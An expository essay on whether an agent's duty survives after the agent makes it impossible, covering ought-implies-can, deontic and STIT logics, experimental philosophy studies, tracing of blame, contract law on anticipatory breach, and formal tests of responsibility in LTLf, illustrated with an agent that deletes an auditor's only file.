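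Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia found a similar sensitivity in other cases. In one, a boat stops at a fallen bridge that blocks the river, and a second bridge has fallen further along. Their classification depends on whether the boat is described as stopping because an obstacle is in front of it or because the river is blocked. Anyone who uses such a program to assign responsibility should therefore try more than one reasonable description of the same events.

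The agent unlocks the file at five but could lock it again at any time before midnight, so unlocking it does not make the loss unavoidable and is not a preventing action. If only actions counted, an agent could remove protections, wait for an automatic process to cause the loss, and never perform a preventing action.

Counting omissions closes this loophole. Just before midnight, the agent could still lock the file and does not. After that the loss is unavoidable, so this last omission prevents the delivery. Unlocking the file at five matters because it created the need to act.

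If a colleague could also have locked the file at that last moment, the loss becomes unavoidable only if both the agent and the colleague fail to lock it, because either one could still save the file. Berreby and colleagues leave responsibility for such sets of choices to future work.

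## Obligation and blame after an agent has made its own duty impossible

If the disk fails and takes the only copy of the auditor's file with it, most people would say that the agent no longer has to deliver the file. It seems outrageous to say the same of an agent that deleted the file itself, yet the reasoning is identical:

1. If an agent ought to do something, it can do it.
2. After the deletion, the agent cannot deliver the file.
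3. So after the deletion, it is not true that the agent ought to deliver the file.
4. The agent chose to delete the file, so an agent can get rid of a duty by making it impossible.

Philosophers call the first step *ought implies can* and usually associate it with Kant. *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) notes that most who accept the principle think it is true by the meaning of the words, just as "bachelor" implies "male". *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’* (Cohen, 2017) adds a time, so that if an agent ought to do something at time t, it can do it at t. On this version, if the agent could deliver the file on Tuesday but cannot on Thursday, it has no obligation on Thursday to deliver it then.

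The standard example comes from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *'Ought' Conversationally Implies 'Can'* (1984). Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to a film instead, simply because he wants to see it, knowing that this will make him miss Brown. The cinema is 65 minutes from the meeting place, so when the film starts he can no longer get there on time. If Adams phones from the cinema at six, it would be natural for Brown to reply that Adams ought to be there by now, even if Brown knows that he can't be.

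### Does the duty survive?

Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that Adams still ought to meet Brown, so the first step of the argument is false. On his view, "ought" only suggests "can". Telling people to do the impossible is usually pointless, so listeners assume the speaker thinks they can do it. The suggestion disappears when the speaker is blaming someone instead of giving advice, as when Brown blames Adams on the phone.

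*'Ought Implies Can'* disputes this explanation. Listeners should be able to work out such a suggestion from the speaker's words, and the speaker should be able to cancel it without contradiction, but the paper argues that "can" does not reliably pass either test. Bradley's *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* suggests instead that the meaning of "ought" varies with context, so the principle seems compelling but is false in many conversations. If so, nobody can use it as a general premise, and the argument about the deleted file fails at the first step.

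Debts give less support than they seem to for the view that duties survive. If you gamble away the rent money, you still owe the rent, but you might earn the money next month, so you have not prevented the debt from being paid. The example shows only that a duty can survive a temporary inability to meet it, which is much less than Adams needs.

Cohen objects that if people keep every duty they are to blame for being unable to fulfil, a lifeguard who is to blame for a child's drowning an hour ago still has a duty to save that child. A defender of persistence can answer that a duty ends when the time for fulfilling it has passed. At half past five, when Adams is in the cinema, he still has a duty to meet Brown, but at seven he no longer does. This answer works for duties with deadlines, but a duty to write to a friend some day has no deadline, so on this view it would continue forever after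 the friend's death.

According to the second answer, the duty lapses, but Adams still did wrong. He had a duty until he could no longer arrive on time, and he violated it by making himself too late. Similarly, someone who kills a neighbour no longer has a duty not to kill that neighbour, since nobody can be killed twice, but the killing was still wrong. On this reading, the fourth step of the argument is true and fairly harmless, because a person who no longer has a duty may still have done wrong.

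This answer changes when the violation occurs. Under Governatori's definition, the agent violates its duty to deliver the file when Friday ends. If the duty lapsed on Wednesday, the agent must have violated something on Wednesday, presumably a further duty not to make delivery impossible.

Whether the duty survived the deletion can matter. Suppose the auditor, who has not heard about the deletion, writes on Thursday that the file is no longer needed. If the duty survived, the auditor has released the agent in time, and the agent never missed a delivery it owed. If the duty lapsed on Wednesday, the auditor can no longer release the agent from it and can at most forgive the wrong already done. Both descriptions seem defensible.

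A third answer is that new duties replace the old one. Adams should phone Brown and apologise. The agent that deleted the file should warn the auditor, help to find other evidence and perhaps pay for the extra work. This answer is compatible with the second, and the two are most convincing together, because the violation explains why the new duties arise.

The new duties don't all have the same source, though. If nobody caused the disk to fail, the agent should still warn the auditor, but it would be odd to demand compensation. The duty to warn arises because delivery has become impossible, whereas the duty to compensate usually depends on who made it impossible.

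### Duties with dates

Deontic logic can express these answers if each duty has a date. Let d be "the auditor gets the file by Friday" and w "the agent tells the auditor that the file is lost". O(Tue, d) means that on Tuesday the agent ought to bring about d.

| Answer | Tuesday | Thursday, after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| the duty persists | O(Tue, d) | O(Thu, d) |
| the duty lapses | O(Tue, d) | not O(Thu, d), but the agent did wrong on Wednesday |
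| another duty replaces it | O(Tue, d) | O(Thu, w) |

Dates also help with a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm raised in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963). A *contrary-to-duty* obligation is one that applies because somebody has broken another. Here is a version without dates:

- The agent ought to deliver the file: O d.
- It ought to be the case that if the agent delivers the file, it does not report it lost: O(d → ¬w).
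- If the agent does not deliver the file, it ought to report it lost: ¬d → O w.
- The agent does not deliver the file: ¬d.

The first two lines imply that the agent ought not to report the loss, and the last two imply that it ought to. All four seem reasonable, but standard deontic logic does not allow contradictory duties. Adding dates to the duties removes the contradiction. On Tuesday the agent ought to deliver the file and not report it lost, and on Thursday the agent ought to report the file lost.

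But this solution works only if the first duty has lapsed by Thursday. If O d and O(d → ¬w) both persist, they still imply on Thursday that the agent should keep quiet about the loss. Anyone who thinks the first duty persists therefore has to give up one of the usual rules for deriving duties from other duties, which is a real drawback.

Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, provide a logic in which duties lapse. An agent "sees to it that" (STIT) something is true if its present action guarantees it, whatever everyone else does. At each stage, at least one of the agent's possible actions is allowed, and the agent ought to see to it that φ if every allowed action guarantees φ.

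If the agent ought to see to it that φ, every allowed action guarantees φ. At least one action is allowed, and every allowed action is possible, so the agent has at least one possible action that guarantees φ. This establishes that "ought" implies "can". After the deletion, no action guarantees delivery, so the agent no longer has a duty to deliver.

The logic also contains the puzzle's last step. Rong and Ding express an agent's power to bring about φ as ◇[a]Xφ, which means that agent a has an option that guarantees φ at the next moment. For example, a phone's owner can end their claim against others selling it by giving the phone away. But an agent that can delete the only copy of a file also has this power when φ is "a has no duty to deliver the file". The formula therefore covers both giving up a right and destroying the means of fulfilling a duty. Rong and Ding acknowledge that legal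 and physical power differ, and offer another formula for legal power.

An odd side effect is that whatever is now unavoidable counts as obligatory, because it is true under every allowed action. After the deletion, the agent "ought" to see to it that the auditor never gets the file. The simplest repair is to count something as a duty only if it is not yet settled.

For a promise without a date, Rong and Ding suggest F O_a[a]φ, which says that at some time agent a will have a duty to see to it that φ. This formalization fails if the agent destroys the only copy of the promised item before that time. The duty never arises, so the formula is false and the agent has apparently violated no duty.

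The same logic can express a better rule for the auditor's file:

O_a ¬[a]¬d

Under this rule, the agent ought not to guarantee that the auditor does not get the file. On Wednesday the agent may wait, because it can still send the file on Thursday, but it may not delete the only copy. At the last moment when sending would still work, waiting also guarantees failure, so the rule forbids it. One formula therefore forbids every preventing action, including the final omission. If d has no deadline, the rule never forbids waiting. The rule's weakness is that it ignores risk. It permits an agent to move the only copy to a disk that fails nine times out of ten, because the move does not guarantee that the auditor goes without the file.

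In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* by Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), a duty persists in later situations unless something explicitly stops it. The paper uses the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world, and is partly meant for software that carries out contracts. In its example, unlocking a door creates a duty to get it locked again. Something is obligatory if it is true in every deontically acceptable situation, whether or not the agent can reach any of those situations. So if the agent unlocks the door and then smashes the lock, the duty to have it locked remains.

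The two logics differ on whether a duty must be defined by situations the agent can still reach. Letting a duty persist after it becomes impossible is a sensible default for tracking what contract parties owe, because a party should not be able to erase a duty by breaking something. But a program that uses this default to choose its next action may keep trying to lock a door that has no lock.

### What people say about impossible promises

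Philosophers on both sides often appeal to what ordinary people would say, and since 2015 several groups have asked them. In *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, Buckwalter and Turri (2015) reported eight online experiments, mostly with about 40 people per version of a story. In the first, 80 participants read that Walter had promised to pick Brown up from the airport but was unable to, because of either a car accident or depression. They chose one of four statements that combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". Of those who read about the accident, 80% chose "obligated" and "not able".

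Other stories gave similar results. In one, a man saw a girl drowning but sudden paralysis made him unable to save her, and 88% of participants said that he ought to save her. The figure was 95% when the man's legs had been paralysed since birth, and also when no human could have swum fast enough. Buckwalter and Turri concluded that ordinary morality rejects the principle that "ought" implies "can".

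Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that the participants were merely summarising the story. Walter first acquires an obligation and then becomes unable to fulfil it, and "obligated, but not able" describes this in the right order. They gave 123 people the story of the accident with different wordings of the answers:

| Wording of the two main answers | Obligated | Not obligated |
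|---|---|---|
| "obligated, but not able" or "not obligated, and not able" | 88% | 12% |
| the same, with the inability first | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| "obligated, even if not able" or "not obligated, because not able" | 5% | 88% |

In a second study with 43 people, those who had chosen "obligated, but not able" were asked whether Walter was *still* obligated after the accident. Of the 31 who had also agreed that he was literally unable to go, 23 said no. In a third study with clearer questions, 126 of 127 people said that Walter no longer had the obligation. The other person wrote that Walter should let Brown know and send somebody else, which is a replacement duty.

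This is strong evidence that the original wording misled people about Walter. It is weaker evidence about the man paralysed from birth, because he was never able to save the girl and "first obligated, then unable" doesn't fit his story. Kurthy and colleagues repeated only the version with sudden paralysis, where 73% denied the obligation.

None of these people made themselves unable to act, so their stories are closer to the failed disk than to Adams. Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016) tested both kinds of inability in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*. In their first experiment, Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon at a place half an hour's drive away. In one version, his car breaks down on the way. In the other, he decides he doesn't want lunch with Brown and stays at home until 11:45. Each participant read both versions and rated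 the statement that at 11:45 it was "still true" that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016) reports 79 participants, which must refer to a single experiment because the second alone had 195.

When the car broke down, 68% of participants denied that Adams still ought to meet Brown, but 60% said he still ought to when he had stayed at home on purpose. Adams was equally unable to arrive in both versions, so the difference in answers must come from how he became unable. Henne and colleagues took this as evidence that "ought implies can" is not true by virtue of meaning, and proposed abandoning the principle "as it is traditionally understood".

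But the 60% may have meant different things. Cohen describes a follow-up by Michael Hannon, who asked the same question about the Adams who stays at home. This time 70% agreed that he still ought to meet Brown. Hannon then asked them to choose between two explanations: that Adams was obligated to do what had become impossible, or that he ought to have met Brown and should have left earlier. Of those who had agreed, 58% chose the second. A few chose neither, so only about a quarter of all participants held that the duty persisted.

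*Qualitative Research Reveals a Potentially Huge Problem for Standard Methods* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) describes a similar result from Kyle Thompson. In Thompson's version, Brown has agreed to meet a friend at the cinema at six and deliberately waits at home until it is too late. On the usual rating scales, participants tended to agree that at 5:50 Brown ought to get there by six, though he couldn't. But when Thompson asked them to think aloud and then interviewed them, almost 90% turned out to accept "ought implies can". They had taken the statement to mean that Brown should have left by 5:45, or that he ought to try.

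Alternatively, people may hear "ought" as a way of blaming. In the second experiment by Chituc and colleagues, Adams's car breaks down on the way to the station, and participants rated whether he ought to keep his promise, whether he could, and whether he was to blame. Among those who understood that he couldn't, "ought" ratings correlated modestly with blame (0.24) and hardly at all with "can" (0.07). When Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed the third experiment in the same way, "ought" correlated with both blame (0.40) and "can" (0.32), so blame does not seem to fully explain the "ought" ratings.

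Cohen adds that people who want to blame Adams have a motive to find a duty he broke. They can find one easily, since he should have left at 11:30. They may then agree with a statement about 11:45 without paying much attention to the time.

In a larger study, *"Ought Implies Can," Framing Effects, and "Empirical Refutations"*, Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi asked 1,070 people about a passenger who stays seated while someone on crutches has to stand. In the version meant to make the passenger unable to give up the seat, the passenger is asleep. People tended to agree that the sleeper ought to give up the seat. Those who rated whether the sleeper *could* give it up also tended to agree, with a median of 5 out of 7. Each person rated only one of the two statements, so the study cannot show that anyone accepted "ought" while rejecting "can".

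In *how ought exceeds but implies can* (2017), John Turri proposes that people use "ought" both to describe responsibilities, which can exceed what a person is able to do, and to encourage someone to act, which makes sense only if that person can. This would explain why Brown can complain that Adams ought to be there but would not tell him to hurry up and arrive on time.

Overall, the experiments favour the view that the duty lapses after a violation. People clearly distinguish Adams from the driver whose car broke down, and most explain the difference by what Adams should have done earlier. A minority seem to believe that the duty persists. A survey could not prove them wrong, but it undermines the claim that persistence is what "ought" means to most people.

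### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

If Adams has no duty to meet Brown at half past five, it may be unclear why we can blame him for missing the meeting at six. After 97% of one group said that Walter was not to blame for what he could not do, Buckwalter and Turri suggested that blame implies can, even though ought does not. But blame cannot require the ability to act at the moment of blame. Cohen points out that a retired governor may be to blame for not having signed a bill twenty years ago, despite being unable to sign it now.

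*Tracing* bases blame on an earlier time, when the agent could still have acted differently. In the usual example, a driver is too drunk to brake in time and hits a pedestrian. The driver cannot do any better at the moment of the collision, but chose to drink earlier in the evening, knowing that they would drive home. The blame for the collision traces back to that choice. In the same way, Adams's blame for missing Brown at six traces back to his decision to see the film. This weakens the case for persistence, because we can explain the blame without a duty that continues after the agent loses the ability to fulfill it.

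Tracing usually requires that the agent was in control at the earlier time and could reasonably have foreseen the later failure. Adams clearly meets both conditions. Cases are harder when the earlier choice left the agent without knowledge rather than without ability. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith describes a doctor who harms a premature baby's eyesight by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor does not know the danger because he or she neglected to read a recent medical journal that explained it. Smith calls the neglected reading a *benighting act* and the treatment an *unwitting wrongful act*.

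The doctor is to blame for not reading the journal. Whether the doctor is also to blame for the treatment is less clear, since by then the doctor was sincerely trying to help. Suppose a second doctor skipped the same article but never had to treat a baby who needed oxygen. If blame extends to the treatment, the first doctor is to blame for more than the second because of luck. If it doesn't, the two are equally to blame, even though only the first injured a baby. Drunk driving raises the same problem, since most drunk drivers don't hit anyone.

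For the auditor's file, suppose the agent turned off its backup check on Monday to save time. On Wednesday it deletes the file in the sincere but false belief that a backup exists. Wednesday's deletion made delivery impossible, but any blame goes back to Monday, when delivery was still perfectly possible. The preventing action and the action that deserves blame can therefore be different actions. (Whether a program can deserve blame at all is a separate question.)

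Manuel Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that the required foresight is often missing. In his best-known example, a manager named Jeff lays people off rudely and callously. Jeff became this way because as a teenager he deliberately made himself more like the jerks who were popular at school. Most people would hold him responsible for how he treats his employees, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. If his behavior can be traced only to choices whose results nobody could have foreseen, tracing cannot explain why he is responsible.

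John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that Vargas describes the outcome too specifically. The young Jeff could not have foreseen these layoffs, but he could reasonably have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly. They argued that this is enough, just as a drunk driver need not foresee which pedestrian they will hit.

This is a good reply, but it should apply only when the earlier choice was unreasonable given what was foreseeable. Almost everything is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough. Anyone who buys a car can foresee that it might one day hurt somebody, and buying a car is not usually wrong. Suppose that in January an agent sets up a rule that erases any file nobody has opened for 30 days, and in June the rule erases the only copy of a file an auditor needs. Nobody could have foreseen this audit in January,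 though anyone could have foreseen that the rule would eventually erase something important. Setting up the rule was probably unreasonable if it erased files without checking for other copies, but probably not if it checked and kept a backup for a year.

### Breach before the due date

Courts have had to decide whether someone can break a contract before performance is due. In *Hochster v De La Tour* (1853), De la Tour had hired Hochster as a courier for a European tour starting on 1 June 1852. On 11 May he wrote that he had changed his mind. Hochster sued on 22 May, and De la Tour argued that he could not have broken the contract before June. The court decided for Hochster. Lord Campbell pointed out that otherwise Hochster would have had to turn down other work and stay ready for a trip that was not going to happen. Lawyers now call a refusal to perform before the due date *anticipatory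 breach*.

De la Tour refused to take Hochster along, but he could still have done so if he had changed his mind again. Lord Campbell nevertheless relied on older cases in which people had made it impossible to keep their own promises. A man who promises to marry one woman on a future day and marries another before then is liable immediately, as is someone who promises to sell particular goods on a future day and first sells them to somebody else.

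Lord Campbell based these people's liability on an implied promise that, until the day for performance comes, neither side will do anything inconsistent with the relationship they have agreed to. He did not base it on impossibility because, strictly speaking, performance was still possible. The first wife might die before the day, or the seller might buy the goods back. The implied promise resembles the further duty that the agent violates on Wednesday by deleting the file, but it is broader, because someone can break it without making performance permanently impossible.

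Later law is stricter if someone has neither refused to perform nor said that they can't. In *Universal Cargo Carriers v Citati* (1957), a shipowner cancelled a contract because the charterer had not found a cargo and seemed unlikely to find one in time. Mr Justice Devlin held that the owner had to prove that the charterer was unable to perform, not just that the owner reasonably believed it, but did not have to prove that the inability was deliberate. An observer who wrongly declares the auditor's file lost would be in the same position as a shipowner who cancels too early.

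After an anticipatory breach, the injured party may treat the contract as over and sue at once, or keep it alive and wait. A party who waits risks losing the claim, as happened in *Avery v Bowden* (1855). A charterer's agent at Odessa repeatedly told a ship's captain that there was no cargo, but the captain stayed and kept asking for one. Before the time for loading ran out, the Crimean War made it illegal to load there. The shipowner lost because, even if the agent's words had amounted to a refusal, the captain had not accepted it, so the contract was still in force when the war ended it.

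## Testing whether an agent is responsible for the prevention

To blame an agent for a failed delivery, we first have to establish that the agent's choices contributed to the failure. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) describes tests for this that a program could run. The tests cover only causal responsibility. The conference version is *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (2025).

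### Winning, pending and losing histories

In their model, the agent and the environment take turns, and the agent moves first. A *strategy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history it may face, and every strategy has to stop eventually. The environment has a strategy too, but the agent knows only an *environment specification*, a formula that limits what the environment can do, such as "the auditor never receives a file that no longer exists". Any environment strategy that obeys the formula is possible.

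For a given principle and specification, every history has one of three values:

| Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| winning (+1) | some strategy meets the principle whatever the environment does | the agent has the file and a connection that cannot fail |
| pending (0) | no strategy is certain to meet it, but some strategy might | the agent has the file, but the auditor's portal may stay closed until after Friday |
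| losing (−1) | no strategy meets it against any environment behaviour that the specification allows | the only copy is gone |

A losing history is one in which the principle is prevented. An unmet principle can be winning, if the agent can be sure of meeting it, or pending, if meeting it also needs some luck. Botelho and colleagues' scale does not make this distinction.

The two approaches also treat outside help differently. Botelho and colleagues' planning check does not account for a technician who might restore an erased file. Here the technician is part of the environment, so the history is only pending. With an empty specification, which allows the environment to do anything, a history is losing only if no continuation satisfies the principle, which corresponds to the monitor's verdict of "permanently violated".

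The agent's moves can only preserve or lower the value of a history, because the value already reflects the best the agent could do. The environment's moves can change only a pending history, which may become winning when the portal opens or losing when the disk fails. So if a disk failure makes delivery impossible, delivery was not certain just before the failure.

### Three kinds of responsibility

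Suppose the auditor has two portals. One of them will be down on Friday, and the agent cannot find out which. De Giacomo and colleagues' definitions distinguish three ways of being responsible for the auditor not getting the file:

- *Passive responsibility*: the outcome occurred, and another strategy would have avoided it against the same environment strategy. For example, the agent has time for one upload and picks the portal that turns out to be down.
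- *Inexcusable passive responsibility*: in addition, the other strategy avoids the outcome in every case where the agent's actual strategy does. For example, the agent has time to use both portals but uses only one, which is down.
- *Active responsibility*: the agent's strategy leads to the outcome whatever the environment does, and the outcome was avoidable. For example, the agent deletes the only copy on Monday.

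An agent that uploaded to the broken portal has an excuse if it had time for only one upload, since the other portal might have been the broken one, but not if it had time to use both, which would have worked either way. The idea comes from Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who argued in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012) that pointing to an alternative does not establish responsibility unless the agent had reason to choose it.

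"Inexcusable" here means only that the agent cannot plead ignorance of what the environment was going to do. An agent that deleted the file to save somebody's life could still be "inexcusably" responsible for the missing delivery.

*Attribution* assigns responsibility after the fact. *Anticipation* applies beforehand, and means that the agent would be responsible in at least one of the cases the specification allows. An agent that plans to use only one portal, even though it has time to try both, anticipates inexcusable passive responsibility. If that portal works, the auditor gets the file and there is no responsibility to attribute.

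Attribution, unlike anticipation, relies on a record of what the environment did, which doesn't show what the environment would have done if the agent had acted differently. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore attribute responsibility if at least one environment strategy that fits the record would support it.

This condition is easy to meet. Suppose the portal opens only on Friday, the agent deletes its copy of the file on Wednesday, and the disk that held it breaks on Thursday. If the disk was going to break anyway, keeping the file would not have helped. But the record is also consistent with the disk breaking only because of the deletion, so the agent counts as passively responsible. To avoid this result, the specification's writer has to state that the disk would have broken regardless. The test therefore doesn't settle cases of pre-emption by itself.

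### From a preventing action to responsibility

For a given principle, one strategy *dominates* another if it succeeds in every case where the other succeeds. A strategy is *dominant* if it dominates all the others. A strategy is *best-effort* if no other strategy succeeds in all the same cases and in at least one more. If the agent has time for only one upload, choosing either portal is best-effort, but neither choice is dominant.

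In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021) developed a way to compute best-effort strategies for agents that cannot be certain of success. They explain informally that an agent with such a strategy does nothing that "would needlessly prevent it from achieving its task".

The first theorem of De Giacomo and colleagues connects these strategies with responsibility:

| The agent anticipates this responsibility for failing | if and only if its strategy |
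|---|---|
| passive | is not dominant |
| inexcusable passive | is not best-effort |
| active | is certain to fail, although some strategy might have succeeded |

An agent can always avoid anticipating inexcusable responsibility because a best-effort strategy always exists, but it cannot always avoid anticipating passive responsibility because a dominant strategy may not exist. For this reason, De Giacomo and colleagues consider inexcusable responsibility the most useful kind for choosing a strategy.

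They do not apply the theorem to preventing actions, but doing so takes a few steps and uses a test from Aminof and colleagues. Under that test, a strategy is best-effort exactly when it achieves the highest available value from every history it can lead to.

1. Before a preventing action, the principle can still be met, so the history has the value 0 or +1.
2. After the action, the history is losing. No strategy can meet the principle any more, including the agent's own.
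3. The agent's strategy prescribed the action. So even before the action, that strategy was certain to fail from this history, and its value there was −1.
4. Some other strategy had the value 0 or +1 there, so the agent's strategy was not best-effort.
5. By the theorem, the agent anticipates inexcusable passive responsibility for the failure.

The better strategy is the same as the agent's own, except that at this point it keeps the file and then does whatever might still get it delivered. It can't do worse by the principle, because the agent's own strategy always fails from here. The reasoning also works after the fact, by a second theorem in which the record of events is added to the environment specification.

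The test also covers omissions, since an agent that lets the last moment for sending the file pass makes the history losing. It even covers a duty without a deadline. Every strategy has to stop eventually, so an agent that keeps putting off sending the file must at some point stop with the file unsent. The rule against guaranteeing failure in Rong and Ding's logic does not cover that case.

An agent that takes a preventing action is not always actively responsible. Suppose the agent's strategy is to delete the file if the disk fills up and send it otherwise. The disk fills up and the agent deletes the only copy. The deletion made delivery impossible, but the strategy was not certain to fail, because the disk might not have filled up. The agent is therefore inexcusably but not actively responsible. This seems odd, since the deletion was as decisive as any other, but the definition of active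 responsibility applies to the whole strategy from the start rather than to each act within it.

### Losing only the guarantee

An agent can also be inexcusably responsible without performing a preventing action. If it could guarantee delivery of the file, giving up that guarantee is not best-effort, even if delivery remains possible. Suppose the agent could send the file safely today but instead moves the only copy to an unreliable disk, which then fails. The disk failure prevents delivery, but the agent had already turned a winning history into a pending one by moving the file.

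| What happens | Value before | Value after | Is the agent inexcusably responsible if delivery fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent deletes the only copy | +1 or 0 | −1 | yes |
| the agent could send the file safely but moves it to an unreliable disk | +1 | 0 | yes |
| the file is already on an unreliable disk and the portal is closed; the disk fails | 0 | −1 | no, unless the agent gave up a better chance earlier |
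| the agent moves the file from one unreliable disk to a worse one while the portal is closed | 0 | 0 | not for this move alone |

This changes the verdict on the disk that failed on Wednesday, where the environment prevented the delivery without anyone's action. If the agent could have sent the file on Tuesday, and the specification allowed for a disk failure at any time, then it gave up a guarantee of delivery by waiting until Wednesday. It is then inexcusably responsible for the missing delivery.

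That verdict is reasonable if the disk was making grinding noises on Tuesday, but harsh if such disks fail once in a thousand years. The specification can only allow or exclude a failure, so anyone using the test has to decide which risks are too small to include.

### A robot, a plant and the rain

De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a robot that looks after a plant. The robot decides in the morning and in the evening whether to water the plant, and it may rain at either time.

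If the plant needs water at least once, the robot can guarantee this by watering it. A robot that never waters the plant on a day without rain is passively responsible for its death, because watering would have worked in any weather. If the robot waters the plant in the morning and evening, it is actively responsible for the plant getting water.

The case is harder if the plant needs water *exactly* once. If the robot waters it in the morning and rain falls in the evening, the robot is passively responsible for the excess, because the rain alone would have been enough. But the robot has an excuse, since a robot that never watered the plant would have failed on a dry day. The rain did the preventing, because the history was still pending after the robot watered the plant and became losing only when it rained. If the evening had been dry and the robot had watered the plant again, the robot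 would have done the preventing.

The excuse is weaker than it seems. The following table adds a fourth strategy, skipping the morning and watering the plant in the evening only if the morning was dry. It shows when each strategy results in exactly one watering, counting each spell of rain as a watering.

| Rain | Water twice | Morning only | Never | Wait and see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes | no | yes |
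| morning only | no | no | yes | yes |
| evening only | no | no | yes | no |
| morning and evening | no | no | no | no |

Waiting succeeds whenever watering only in the morning does, and also when it rains only in the morning. So the morning strategy should not count as best-effort, but it does in the model because the weather there may react to the robot. For example, it might rain in the evening only if the robot had not watered the plant in the morning. Then the morning strategy would succeed and waiting would fail.

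An environment specification cannot require the weather to ignore the robot. If it allows both rain and dry spells after everything the robot might do, it also allows every combination of them. This is a sensible precaution when the environment includes other agents, who do react. With real weather, it gives the robot an excuse it doesn't deserve. (A robot that waits, waters the plant after a dry morning and then gets rain has an excuse either way, because never watering would fail on a dry day.)

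### How much computation the tests need

De Giacomo and colleagues worked out how the difficulty of each test grows with the size of its inputs:

| Does the agent anticipate … responsibility? | Size of the principle | Size of the environment specification | Size of the agent's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| passive | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |
| inexcusable passive | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |
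| active | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |

2EXPTIME means that the worst-case running time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the input. This number is about four billion for n = 5 and has 309 digits for n = 10. The tests for attributing passive and inexcusable passive responsibility from a record are equally hard, but their running time grows only polynomially with the length of the record.

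An investigator can use a long log and a complicated strategy, but should keep the principle and the description of the world short. "Deliver by Friday" is short enough, since a monitor for it needs only a few states. A detailed description of an office network, covering every way its disks and people might behave, could make the test infeasible.

These are worst cases, and two results are more encouraging. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) notes that if the world is described as a planning domain, which lists actions and their possible effects, finding a best-effort strategy takes only singly exponential time in the size of that description. In *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023), the best of several implementations outperformed leading tools that look only for strategies certain to succeed. Both results are about finding strategies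 rather than assigning responsibility, and the work of De Giacomo and colleagues is theoretical. But finding a best-effort strategy is a good way for an agent to avoid needless prevention, and it is in the same complexity class as finding a strategy certain to succeed.

### When two agents each delete a copy

Suppose the auditor's file has two copies, and a different agent controls each. Both agents delete their copies at the same moment. Delivery is now impossible, but neither deletion alone would have made it so.

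De Giacomo and colleagues leave cases with several agents for future work, but suggest treating the other agents as part of each agent's environment. On that approach, neither agent performed a preventing action, because the other might have kept its copy. But each could have guaranteed delivery by keeping its own copy, assuming one copy is enough and nothing else can go wrong. Each gave up that guarantee, so both are inexcusably responsible.

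*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) defines an agent's responsibility when several agents follow fixed plans. An agent is actively responsible if its own actions guaranteed an avoidable outcome, and passively responsible if it could have avoided the outcome while everyone else acted as they did. The paper also adapts *contributive responsibility* from Braham and van Hees. An agent is contributively responsible if it belongs to some group whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the rest of the group's actions would not have been enough to guarantee it.

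They needed the third kind because sometimes neither of the first two applies to anyone. In their example, three men push a car off a cliff, and any two of them could have done it. No one man's pushing guaranteed the fall, so none is actively responsible. No one man could have stopped the fall by not pushing, so none is passively responsible. But any two of the men pushing together guaranteed the fall, and both were needed for that guarantee, so all three are contributively responsible.

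The auditor's file can produce all of these patterns, depending on how its parts fit together:

| What the agents delete | Active | Passive | Contributive |
|---|---|---|---|
| two copies, either of which is enough | neither | both | both |
| a file and its only decryption key, both of which are needed | both | neither | both |
| three fragments, any two of which are enough | none | none | all three |

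In the file and key case, each agent can say that delivery would have failed anyway because of the other. Under passive responsibility, this excuse works for both agents, which is a good reason not to rely on that criterion alone.

Parker and colleagues proved that if an outcome was avoidable, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. The actions of the whole group guarantee the outcome. Suppose agents are then removed from the group one at a time. Because the outcome was avoidable, it is no longer guaranteed once everyone has been removed, so the removal of some agent must end the guarantee. That agent is contributively responsible. But the proof assumes that agents' actions and the starting state determine everything that happens. A disk that fails at random would therefore have to count as an agent, and it might be the agent found responsible.

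They also proved that if agents who cannot communicate each choose a plan for which they do not anticipate passive responsibility for failing, they will succeed together whenever success is possible. The agents with the file and the key can both do this by keeping what they have.

### When the agents act in turn

If the two agents delete their copies on different days, only the second deletion is a preventing action. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, describe a kind of responsibility that fits this case exactly, in which an agent's action "eliminated the last possibility of a non-harmful outcome". When agents act one at a time, at most one can be responsible in this way. A rule that blamed only that agent would be unfair here and reward whoever deleted first.

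Mohsen and Naumov mainly use another definition, under which an agent is responsible if at some point it had a strategy that would have avoided the harm whatever the others did. Both agents with copies are responsible under this definition, since each could have kept its own. Keeping the copies under separate control therefore provides what they call two-oversight, where at least two agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. They proved that if redistributing control over the decisions can achieve oversight by k agents, then k agents are enough to do it, and they gave an efficient algorithm for finding such an arrangement.

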